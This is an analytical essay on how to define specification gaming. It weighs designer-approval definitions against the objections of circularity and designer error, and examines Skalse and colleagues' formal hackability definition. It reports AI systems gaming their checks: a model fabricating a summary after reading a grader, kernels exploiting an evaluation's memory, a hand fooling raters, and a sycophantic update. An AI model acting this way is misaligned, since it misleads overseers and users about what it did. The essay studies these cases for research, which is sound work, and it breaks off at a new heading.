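# Defining specification gaming by designer approval: the circularity and designer-error objections

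## What specification gaming is and how designer approval defines it

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the stated objective of a task in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Researchers also call it reward hacking. It arises because the people who train and test AI systems can rarely measure what they want directly, so they measure something close to it. For example, they may use test results to measure whether code works, a game score to measure progress, or a user's rating to measure how helpful an answer is. A system under enough pressure to raise the measure will sometimes find a way to do so without improving what it was meant to measure.

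Whether a behaviour is gaming depends on the task's purpose, and people usually determine that purpose by looking to the system's designers. Under this rule, the system gamed the task if its designers would reject the result, and found a clever solution if they would welcome it. The best-known definitions in the field rely on some form of this rule. Two objections to it are that it is circular and that it ties the concept to people who may be mistaken, self-interested or undecided.

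Specification gaming is common enough for its definition to matter. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that every frontier model they tested sometimes gamed its task in most of their eight settings. Rates vary widely among newer models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

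### A robot arm and two Lego bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule that assigns the number is called the reward function. The obvious reward function for this task gives 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise, but it failed when the arm started from scratch. An arm that moves at random for seven and a half seconds practically never stacks a brick, so it practically never receives a reward of 1 to learn from.

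The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, known as shaping rewards. The arm got 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for the finished stack. But a reward function needs a condition that a computer can check, and "grasping" isn't one, so they counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick", as they wrote in their table of rewards.

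Whether the brick counts as lifted depends on which part of it is measured. At some stage in the design, the designers measured from the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on the blog of the AI company DeepMind that retells the case, identifies the point as the bottom face. Flipping the brick puts that face on top, so the arm could collect the reward for grasping without the relatively difficult task of picking the brick up.

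The post reads as though the reward grew with the height of the face. At least one reader asked why, in that case, the arm did not put the brick upside down on top of the other one, where the face would be higher still. In a reply under the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming*, a co-author explained that the reward was the same for any height above 3 cm, and that flipping the brick was the easiest way to reach that height.

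The case illustrates most of the vocabulary. The specification is everything that conveys the task to the system: the reward function, any tests and instructions, and the environment it acts in. Height was a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the thing one wants. The flip was an exploit, a behaviour that scores well through a flaw in the specification. In formal work, the proxy's counterpart is the true reward, which represents what is really wanted. Often nobody can write that function down. In this case it was possible, with 1 for a stack and 0 for anything else, but the function was useless for training on its own.

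### Two definitions and an admission

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of specification gaming cases in April 2018, with about thirty entries. Its definition covers solutions that literally satisfy the stated objective but fail to solve the problem "according to the human designer's intent". Krakovna conceded that the category was somewhat vague and said that it was meant for clear hacks rather than poor solutions. She applied this distinction by hand, going through the entries to separate gaming from behaviour that was simply surprising.

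The Lego experiment shows why this takes judgement. Popov and colleagues list the flip as one of several "unexpected failure cases". In another, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have cut off the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. That looks like gaming too. In a third, the arm learned a grasp unsuitable for stacking. It may have exploited a loose definition of grasping, or it may just have grasped badly.

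The 2020 definition, by Krakovna and her co-authors, is tighter. It describes specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This sets two conditions. Anyone with the reward function and a recording of the arm can check the first. Checking the second requires knowing whose intention counts, and the post indicates that it is the designer's when it says the flip comes "at the expense of what the designer actually cares about". Later wordings keep the same structure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes that Krakovna co-wrote, describes strategies that do well under the given objective but poorly under "the designer's actual criterion of success". The US standards agency NIST refers to "unintended solutions that provide a high reward" without saying whose intentions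 count.

The definition refers to people because nothing in the learning process separates good surprises from bad ones. Dharna and colleagues write that optimization "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". The search for a higher score produced both the flipped brick and Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played to the astonishment of human experts and which helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place the two results at opposite ends of a spectrum but admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

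They do order the spectrum by how correct the specification is. The system's ingenuity produces welcome novelties when the specification is correct and flipped bricks when it is faulty. But on their account, a specification is correct when it accurately reflects what the designer intended, so placing a new case on the spectrum still requires knowing the designer's intent.

Even a single designer may both approve and disapprove of the same exploit. The 2020 post points out that an exploit is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, since the algorithm has found a novel way to do exactly what it was told, but a problem for someone who wants stacked bricks. Popov and colleagues plausibly wanted both to develop learning algorithms and to get the bricks stacked.

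### The approval test and its versions

Under the approval test, a behaviour is specification gaming if and only if the designers would reject it. The test turns "fails to achieve what the designer intended" into a question that a person can answer. It is meant for behaviours that score well. If a robot arm drops the brick, it earns no reward, and nobody would call that gaming even though the designers would reject it.

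"Would reject" is ambiguous, and people who use the test do not always say which sense they mean. The test can refer to what the designers intended before the system ran. It can also refer to actual approval, which is what they say when they see the behaviour, given whatever knowledge and motives they have. Or it can refer to idealized approval, the verdict they would give if they were better placed, for example if they knew exactly how the system got its score or had taken time to reflect. Definitions based on what a designer would not want if they understood the behaviour use idealized approval.

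All three give the same result for the Lego flip, which may be partly why it is such a convenient example. Popov and colleagues had written that the task was to stack the bricks, they called the flip a failure when they saw it, and no fact about it would have changed their minds.

In other cases, whether a result counts as specification gaming depends on which version of the definition is used. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn set a program to search for arrangements of optical equipment that would produce complex forms of quantum entanglement. Krenn assumed that the resources allowed to the program limited the result to nine dimensions, but the program returned ten. As Krenn told Dharna and colleagues, it took days of discussion to work out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, and the finding then opened up a productive line of research. After understanding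 the result, Krenn fully approved of it. Whether it went against Krenn's prior intention depends on whether the limit was part of that intention or only a prediction, and designers seldom separate the two in advance.

People can also approve of behavior because they misperceive it. In a grasping task that human judges scored from video, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The judges approved, but would not have done so if they had seen it from another angle.

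Despite this looseness, one advantage of the test is that it can be applied, since the designers are often available to ask. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, says of reward hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it", and then describes how much harder it is to define formally. A formal definition has to specify what made the proxy reasonable to optimize in the first place, and how badly a system must do by the true reward before it counts as hacking. Someone who asks the designers can skip both questions.

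A method can also pass the test even if nobody foresaw it. As a reader of *Specification gaming* put it, we don't want to tell the agent how to do its task, but we still want it done correctly. A rule against every unplanned method would have excluded Krenn's ten dimensions along with the flipped brick.

Defining specification gaming by designer approval also spares designers from listing every forbidden trick, a list they would never finish. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained on battles in the video game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units. The agents learned to let the enemies' shields recover so they could damage them again. The researchers closed that loophole, but the agents then broke the simulator itself. The researchers easily recognized both exploits, though no list drawn up after the first would have included the second.

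### Whose approval

Popov and colleagues set the task, wrote the reward function and wanted the bricks stacked, so "the designer" could only mean them. With a language model, different people usually fill these roles. A company trains the model, someone else writes the task in the prompt, perhaps with tests to grade the answer, and a third person may have to rely on the result.

The term "reward hacking" is used for two different phenomena. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model comes to score highly during training through behaviour that its developers would rather their reward function had not rewarded. The designers here are the people who wrote the training reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task that someone gives it in the prompt. The designers are then whoever wrote that task, and they may have had no part in the training.

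Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who make a similar distinction between training and deployment, give a clear example of task gaming. They asked models to complete several written tasks and save the answers, but one of the task files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

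Rogero (2026) gives an example of the other kind in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to score mentions of goblins highly, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins as a result. The models had not cheated on any user's task, but the developers plainly had not wanted this behavior. The two kinds often occur together, because a cheat that is rewarded in training can reappear when the model does tasks for users, but either can occur without the other.

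We can't answer "would the designers reject it?" without saying who the designers are. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use a definition that covers high-scoring actions that are unintended by a model's "developers or users". Read literally, this makes a behaviour gaming if either group did not intend it, even when the other did. It is safer to define the designers as the people who set the task and wrote its specification, and to treat users and others affected as separate parties, even when one person has both roles.

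*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how easily "user" and "designer" can be used for the same party. It reports that models which cheated on METR's tasks showed awareness that this was not in line with "user intentions", and disavowed cheating when asked. METR had set those tasks, so the user was the designer. METR also tried putting the approval test into the prompt. When told to solve a task "only using methods the task's designer likely intended", the model cheated at a rate of 95 percent, against 80 percent with the original wording, according to figures that Rogero reprints. This is not evidence against designer approval as a definition, because a model can know what the designers would reject and do it anyway.

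### Two objections

The first objection concerns whether the Lego arm's flip is gaming because the designers reject it, or whether they reject it because it is gaming. If their rejection is what makes it gaming, they need no reason for it, and a perfectly good stack would also be gaming if they rejected it because the arm moved in an ugly way. If they reject the flip because of something they noticed, such as the arm collecting a reward for grasping when it grasped nothing, then the definition should state that feature, and their verdict is only evidence of it. The difficulty becomes practical when the designers are not there to ask. People guessing the verdict will be tempted to reason that the designers would reject the behaviour because it is gaming, which is what they were trying to decide. A definition is inferentially circular when one can check its conditions only by first settling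 whether the term applies.

Even if the first objection were answered and the designers' verdict were a fact we could find out, the second would remain, because the concept would depend on those particular people. They may misjudge what the system did, like the people who watched the robot hand, or they may understand it perfectly and want the wrong thing. They may also have a stake in the answer. A company whose model sets a record through a loophole, for example, has a reason to call the loophole ingenuity. Or they may have no view at all. Krakovna and colleagues remark that the false assumptions behind a bad specification are mostly details that "simply never occurred to the designer", and designers may have no settled wish about a case they never thought of.

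## Checking whether the definition is circular

A definition is circular when the conditions for applying a term include the term itself. Many philosophers treat this as a fault in itself, since such a definition seems to tell people nothing new. Garcia (2024), in *Circular Definitions of ‘Good’ and the Good of Circular Definitions*, disagrees. One of Garcia's examples defines bachelors as the people who identify as bachelors. The word recurs, but anyone can find out how a man identifies by asking him, without checking whether he is married. The definition gives the wrong result for a husband who thinks of himself as a bachelor, but that fault is separate from its circularity.

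In 1997 the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone introduced inferential circularity to distinguish harmful circular definitions from harmless ones. By that standard, the approval test is harmfully circular only if people must decide whether a behaviour is gaming before they can check the test's conditions. Merely using the word "gaming" twice in a sentence doesn't matter much.

J. A. Burgess added a refinement in 2008. Someone who checks a condition may be trying to confirm it or to falsify it, and a definition can be circular for one purpose and usable for the other. Garcia retells the pair of definitions with which Burgess showed this:

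- Something is a cow if and only if King Charles knows that it is a cow.
- Something is a cow if and only if King Charles believes that it is a cow.

Asking the king is enough to find out whether he believes that Bessie is a cow, and nobody has to examine Bessie, whichever answer he gives. Humberstone called this a protective embedding: the claim that Bessie is a cow is embedded under "believes", so its truth doesn't have to be checked. "Knows" gives no such protection, because nobody can know something false. To confirm that the king knows Bessie is a cow, someone has to establish that she is a cow, which was the original question. It is still easy to show that the king doesn't know it if he doesn't believe it, because knowing something requires believing it.

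A cow can't be defined as whatever the king believes is a cow, because a horse would then become a cow whenever he mistook it for one. Defining a cow as whatever he knows is a cow avoids that problem, but the definition is circular and still leaves out every cow he has never heard of. Definitions of gaming that rely on the designers' verdict face much the same choice.

### Four wordings

People who rely on designer approval rarely fix its exact wording, and small changes decide whether it is circular. On four possible versions, a high-scoring behaviour is gaming if and only if the designers:

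1. would reject it;
2. would judge it to be gaming;
3. would correctly recognise it as gaming;
4. would reject it because it exploits a loophole.

The Lego arm that flipped its brick is a good test case because nobody disputes that it was specification gaming. The arm received the reward for grasping without grasping anything.

Defining gaming as what the designers would reject isn't circular, because the condition doesn't use the word "gaming". A stranger could learn from the paper by Popov and colleagues that they considered the flip a failure. When the designers are absent, people who have to guess their verdict can use other evidence, such as the written description of the task or the designers' reactions to similar behaviour. If they argue in a circle anyway, that is a mistake in their reasoning and doesn't make the definition circular.

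The definition's main problem is that it covers too much. Designers may also reject a successful stack because it is ugly, or so slow that the experiment becomes impractical, though the arm has not gamed anything in either case. Speed is sometimes part of the purpose, for instance if the arm is meant for a production line. But if we count every reason for rejection as part of the purpose after the fact, "gaming" just means "high-scoring and unwanted", and Krakovna's distinction between hacks and poor solutions disappears.

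The definition can handle the slow stack by asking whether the designers would judge the behaviour to be gaming, because designers can dislike a behaviour without calling it gaming. The term now appears in its own definition, but this isn't circular, because it only describes the content of the designers' judgment, just as "cow" only described the content of a belief. An outside auditor could send Popov and colleagues a recording of the flip, ask whether they consider it gaming, and write down the reply without having an opinion.

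Popov and colleagues could not use the definition that way themselves. Suppose they are unsure whether the arm that learned a grasp unsuitable for stacking was gaming its specification. Under the definition, the answer depends on their own judgement, which they haven't yet made. Either answer would be correct once they gave it, so the definition can't help them decide. *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, a forum post, describes the same problem with a circular pair of definitions of "big dog" and "small dog", under which "any dog could be big or small".

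The post grew out of a discussion of a more useful kind of circularity in statistics. A clustering program assigns each data point to the group whose parameters fit it best, and computes each group's parameters by averaging the points in it. This works because the data stay fixed. The program can repeat the two steps until nothing changes, and the steps would alter most other groupings. Designers could similarly sort some cases, write a rule that fits them, and sort again. But they would have to base their sorting on some feature of the cases, such as whether the arm was holding the brick. Whether a case counted as gaming would then depend on that feature, and the designers' judgement would only be a way of detecting it.

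A defender could reply that some properties do depend on how things appear to people. Burgess defended the view that a thing is red if and only if it appears red to suitable observers in normal circumstances. Because the condition is about how the thing appears, an experimenter can check it without first establishing that the thing is red. If gaming is like redness, the designers' judgement could settle what counts as gaming, provided someone specified which designers are suitable observers, perhaps fully informed ones. But gaming looks more like being a cow, in that people can point to further evidence for it. People who see red usually have nothing further to point to, while designers who call the flip gaming can point to a grasping reward and an empty gripper, which somebody who has never met the designers can also see.

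Adding "correctly" excludes cases where designers mistake a genuine stack for a trick, but it also requires them to know that a behaviour is gaming, not just believe it. To confirm that Popov and colleagues correctly recognised the flip as gaming, one has to establish that it was gaming. As with the king, it is still easy to show that the condition is not met, and here that is a drawback. If the designers would not call a behaviour gaming, it does not count as gaming under the definition. Designers watching the robot hand that hovered between camera and object might have been fooled, and the hover would then not count as gaming because it had deceived them.

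It seems reasonable for an outsider to take the designers' word about what counts as gaming, as people take a vet's word about cows, if the designers have a good record. To compile that record, somebody must have compared their earlier verdicts with the right answers, and so needed another way to recognise gaming.

The wording that mentions a loophole is closest to what people usually mean, and it excludes slow and ugly stacks by requiring a particular reason for the rejection. But if a loophole is a way to score well without achieving what the specification was meant to achieve, then exploiting one is the same as gaming, and the definition is still circular. The designers could instead describe the loophole independently. For the flip, they could specify that the measured point on the brick was more than 3 cm above the table while the arm was not holding the brick. Anyone can check that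 from a recording, so this version isn't circular, but an observer who has checked it hardly needs to ask whether the designers would reject the result.

"Because" is also ambiguous, since people can reject something because they wrongly believe it exploits a loophole. If the designers only need to believe in the loophole, the definition again depends on their judgement, including their mistakes. If the loophole has to be real, someone has to go back to the farm to check that it exists.

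### Reasons of the wrong kind

"Would reject" covered too much because designers can reject a behaviour for reasons unrelated to gaming. Philosophers know this difficulty from theories that define value by people's attitudes. Fitting-attitude theories explain facts about value by facts about which responses are fitting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*. For example, a person is admirable if it is fitting to admire them. On one popular version, something is valuable if and only if there are reasons to value it.

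The philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a demon who will punish you severely unless you desire a saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to desire the mud, but the mud is still worthless. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. A demon could also give you a reason not to value something good, by threatening to kill anyone who values it.

Counting only reasons that come from the object itself doesn't solve the problem, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2006) explain in *Buck-Passing and the Right Kind of Reasons*. If the demon demands that you admire him, his determination to punish you is a fact about the object of your admiration, but it doesn't make him admirable. Restricting the reasons this way does even less to help define gaming, because slowness and ugliness are also facts about the behaviour.

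Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also reject Jonas Olson's stricter rule that a reason of the right kind may not refer to the attitude it supports. The rule excludes the demon's threat, which refers to admiration. But an admirable person may be more admirable for not caring whether people admire them, and the rule would exclude this good reason too, because it also refers to admiration.

The equivalent rule for gaming would ignore any reason for rejection that mentions the designers' approval. It would usefully exclude a manager's threat to dismiss everyone who approves the result. But it would also exclude the best reason for rejecting what the robot hand did, which is that it won approval by hovering, without grasping anything. In some of the clearest cases of gaming, a system tries to win approval by a trick, so this remedy may work even worse for gaming than it does for value.

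The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further replies to the demon example. Some philosophers say the threat is not a reason to value the mud, only a reason to want to value it or to get oneself to value it. Others define value by fittingness, which they treat as basic, rather than by reasons. On their view, the mud does not merit being valued, whatever the demon does. Critics of this second view object that fittingness is uninformative. The same objection applies to defining gaming as behaviour that merits rejection as gaming, because the definition gives little help to someone trying to judge a doubtful recording.

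### A deliberately circular definition

If no remedy works, one can accept the circle. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen propose, as a fallback, that the right reasons for favouring an object are the ones that invoke whatever makes it valuable. Garcia sets this out as three conditions. Something has value if and only if:

1. it has properties that make it valuable;
2. there are reasons to adopt attitudes towards it;
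3. those properties explain why there are such reasons.

The definition doesn't count the saucer of mud as valuable, because the reason to desire it comes from a threat, which doesn't make the mud valuable. But reaching that result requires already knowing what makes things valuable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen concede that their definition is inferentially circular and think this is tolerable for central concepts. They think such a definition serves less to supply criteria than to show people who already have the concepts how they are connected.

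A definition of gaming can follow the same pattern. A high-scoring behaviour is gaming if and only if it has features that make it gaming and the designers would reject it because of them. The flip qualifies, since the designers reject it for earning the grasping reward without a grasp. The ugly stack does not, because ugliness doesn't make a behaviour gaming. Unlike the definition of value, which concerns reasons that exist whether or not anyone acts on them, this definition still depends on what particular people would do.

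Someone who can already tell gaming from poor work could learn from the definition that a designer's rejection is not enough to make a behaviour gaming, and that they should ask the designers for their reason and check whether it has to do with gaming. They could also show, without circularity, that a behaviour is not gaming by finding that the designers would not reject it. But a newcomer could not learn from the definition which features make a behaviour gaming. The definition also would not settle a dispute between two people who agree on all the facts. If one thinks that collecting the grasping reward with a useless grasp is gaming, and the other thinks the arm just grasped badly, both can accept the definition and still disagree.

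This limitation is close to an objection in Reisner's (2009) *Abandoning the Buck Passing Analysis of Final Value*, which doubts the whole approach to value, not just one technical detail. As Garcia reports the argument, a successful analysis should let people use the conditions to judge whether the concept applies. In practice, they use their grasp of the concept to judge whether the conditions are met. People dismiss the demon's threat as the wrong kind of reason because they can already see that the mud is worthless. Similarly, they dismiss ugliness because they already know that an ugly stack isn't gaming.

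Bykvist (2023), in *They Smiled at the Good and Frowned at the Bad*, is more sympathetic to the circular definition of value and defends it as a way to avoid the demon problem. But Bykvist doubts that it counts as an analysis, because nobody can understand its conditions without first understanding goodness, or find out which things meet them without knowing which things are good. It may be only "an informative conceptual truth".

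One of Garcia's two replies concerns the label "analysis". Burgess distinguished definitions that teach a concept to beginners from those that clarify it for people who already have it, as a rule of grammar can for a fluent speaker. A definition meant only to clarify hasn't failed if beginners can't learn from it, and whether to call it an analysis is largely a matter of choice.

The more ambitious reply is that the definition isn't inferentially circular. A property can "make" something valuable in the sense that the thing ends up valuable, or only in the sense that the property contributes towards its value. For example, a contrast of blue and orange can contribute towards beauty in a crudely done painting that isn't beautiful. A critic can establish that the colours contribute without first establishing that the painting is beautiful. If the definition requires only contributing properties,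 one can check that condition before settling whether the object has value. One might object that a contributing property must at least make the thing valuable in some respect. Garcia answers by analogy that complexity may contribute towards consciousness in a system that isn't conscious in any respect.

This reply works at least as well for gaming. A model that reads the script that will grade its answers has done something that counts towards gaming, but it may still do the task honestly. An auditor can confirm that the model read the script before deciding whether it gamed the task, but still has to know why reading the grading script counts towards gaming when reading the instructions doesn't. Garcia accepts the corresponding point about value, that one can't grasp what it is to contribute to value without grasping what it would be to succeed. So the contributory version makes cases easier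 to check, but doesn't make the concept easier to learn.

A circular definition is also harder to excuse for specification gaming than for value. Garcia thinks that value is "inescapably mysterious", and that a definition is therefore more accurate if it leaves some of the mystery in place. But specification gaming is a working term for sorting the behaviour of AI systems, and the people who use it need criteria, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen were prepared to do without.

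### The formal definition

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the phenomenon. It concerns policies, which are rules for how a system acts in each situation, possibly with some randomness. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards possibly counting for less. Two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to an environment and a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

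J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one function and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms (1 to 0), while the owner ranks them the other way (2 to 1). This reversal makes the pair of reward functions hackable. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

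A simplified version of the Lego arm task gives a second example. Suppose each attempt earns a single reward for the furthest stage it reaches. Popov and colleagues' values were 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for "grasping" it and 1 for a stack. One policy always flips the brick. A clumsy policy stacks it one time in ten and otherwise only reaches it, which gives an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2125. A skilled policy stacks it nine times in ten and otherwise only reaches it, which gives 0.9125. The last two columns show what each policy is worth to someone who wants stacked bricks and to someone who wants a brick turned over to inspect its underside.

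| Policy | Reward used in training | Value if the designer wants a stack | Value if the designer wants the underside on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flips | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Clumsy stacking | 0.2125 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Skilled stacking | 0.9125 | 0.9 | 0 |

For the designer who wants a stack, switching from clumsy stacking to flipping raises the training reward from 0.2125 to 0.25 but lowers the designer's value from 0.1 to 0, so the two functions are hackable. Switching from flipping to skilled stacking raises both. An arm that found the skilled policy would therefore get less reward if it went back to flipping, which fits the caution of Skalse and colleagues that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

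This definition is not circular, because every number in the table follows from the rewards and the policies, without anyone first deciding whether a flip is gaming. But it classifies pairs of reward functions, not individual behaviours, and it counts nearly all pairs as hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

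The cleaning robot shows why. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom was safe as long as the robot had to choose a fixed set of rooms. But suppose it can also clean the whole house with probability 0.8 and otherwise do nothing. This policy earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in reward and is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the owner. Always cleaning just the attic and the bedroom earns 2 and is worth 2. That is more reward but less value to the owner, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Someone judging a particular case already suspects that the reward and the purpose diverge somewhere, so they learn little from the definition.

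The definition also treats the two functions alike, so the same pairs remain hackable if J₁ and J₂ are swapped. Skalse and colleagues find this "counter-intuitive", since their motivation was to compare a proxy with a true reward. They consider counting only changes that raise the proxy, but this makes no difference, because whenever the two functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy in one direction. They also define a one-sided relation, simplification, in which one function may rank policies as equal where the other ranks one higher, but may not reverse a ranking or break a tie. This doesn't identify the true reward either, because a proxy can be cruder than what the designer wants, as with the cleaning robot, or more detailed, as with the Lego arm, whose designers wanted 1 for a stack and 0 for anything else.

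So the label "true" has to come from outside the mathematics, and whether the flip counts as an exploit depends on who supplies it. If the arm and its training stay the same but the designer wants to see the underside, moving from clumsy stacking to flipping raises both the training reward and the true reward, so the flip is a success. Skilled stacking is now the exploit, because it raises the training reward from 0.25 to 0.9125 but lowers this designer's value from 1 to 0.

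The two designers' functions are also hackable with respect to each other, since moving from clumsy stacking to flipping raises the score on one and lowers it on the other, yet neither is a proxy for anything. The formula shows only that two rankings conflict, which happens whenever two people want different things from the same robot. The conflict counts as gaming only once someone decides whose ranking states the purpose. Some later definitions add another element, such as a reference policy for comparison, but this one takes the true reward as given, including any mistakes by the person who wrote it.

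## Checking whether the designers were mistaken

Suppose a team of designers reviews 100 high-scoring solutions to a programming task. In this invented example, 80 of the solutions do what the task was for and 20 score well through a flaw in the tests. The designers are careful, but they misjudge some of each:

| | Designers approve | Designers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 76 | 4 | 80 |
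| Exploits a flaw | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

They made nine mistakes. The five wrongful approvals let broken code into use, and the four wrongful rejections threw away good work.

If we define gaming as whatever the designers reject, the 19 rejected solutions become exploits, the 81 approved ones become honest, and the number of mistakes falls to zero. It would also be zero if the designers had tossed a coin for each solution. Hiring a second reviewer who caught the other five exploits wouldn't improve their error rate, because it would already be zero.

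Measuring an error rate requires a standard separate from the verdicts being measured. In *EvilGenie*, a set of test tasks for catching reward hacking by coding agents, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) asked language models to judge 308 submissions. Compared with human reviewers' answers, GPT-5 wrongly flagged three submissions and missed two. The reviewers' own error rate is unknown because nobody checked their answers against another standard. Gabor and colleagues concede that there was a reasonable case for GPT-5's answer in nearly all the disputes on the most troublesome problems.

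Designers can be wrong about the facts or about the aim. They make an error of fact when they misjudge what the system did, for example by believing that a program calculated an answer it had copied. They make an error of aim when they understand what the system did but want the wrong thing. Either error can lead them to approve an exploit or reject good work.

### Wrongful approval

The robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object comes from a 2017 experiment, in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated hand to grasp objects without writing a reward function for grasping. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, a person watched two short clips of the hand and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The algorithm inferred a reward function from many such choices. The raters had not designed the experiment, but their choices served as its specification,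 and they approved the hovering after seeing only a flat picture from a single angle. The researchers noticed that the hand only appeared to grasp the object, and they added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

A company's own engineers can make the same kind of error even with much better evidence. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Each kernel had to give the same output as a reference version written in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and its score was how many times faster it ran. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. On the release page, Lange and colleagues also announced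 a speed-up of 381 times for one operation.

The company relied on an automatic comparison of outputs, and its researchers also checked the top kernels by hand, testing their accuracy over a range of inputs and looking for code that exploited the test. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that they had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, so they had some warning that it could exploit the test.

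A Twitter user who tested the kernels helped to show that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which the designers had missed. The exploit let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Within days the company admitted this, added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologised, and said that it was revising its results. In September the team published a new run on 200 of the tasks in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times once they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws.

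Other researchers no longer accept the original archive's label "correct" without checking it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison with Sakana's kernels on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest Sakana kernel marked correct, had a language model review its code, and moved on to the next fastest if the reviewer found gaming. For their own kernels, they also estimated the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work, and flagged any kernel that took over 10 percent less time than that. Unless the measurement or the estimate is off, such a kernel has skipped part of the calculation, whether or not anyone approves of it.

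OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 is harder to classify. The company reported that May that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began to roll the update back on 28 April. It said the training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers.

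If actual approval decides what counts as gaming, Sakana's kernels were not gaming on the day of the announcement and became gaming a few days later, when the company changed its mind, even though the code was the same. It is much more natural to say the company discovered that some kernels had been gaming the evaluation all along. A defender could count only the designers' final verdict, but no verdict is final in a useful sense. If the outsider had never looked, the company's final verdict might have been its announcement.

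### Wrongful rejection

In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. According to Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalled that Go players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. People in DeepMind's London office were unsure for the next hour or two what AlphaGo was planning, but the doubts disappeared when it won.

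Nobody with authority over AlphaGo rejected the move, so this was only a near miss. The designers had specified the goal as winning, which a computer can check, so nobody had to approve each move. If AlphaGo had learned from people choosing between moves, as the claw learned from people choosing between clips, the raters would probably have marked Move 37 down.

Poker suggests one reason experts reject good work. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet everything it had to win a pot of 100 or 200 dollars. Noam Brown, who led the project, told an interviewer that many top players had long ignored such bets because bad players make them for no reason. They had learned a reliable sign of poor play, but it misled them when a strong player made such a bet for a good reason. A reviewer who has seen many exploits could make the same mistake with a strange but legitimate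 program.

The 10 percent margin in the kernel study guards against this kind of error. A smaller margin would catch more exploits, but it would also flag legitimate kernels that ran close to the hardware's limit and were measured as slightly faster than they were. The designers of a check have to weigh wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections, which they can do only if both are possible.

### When the tests are wrong

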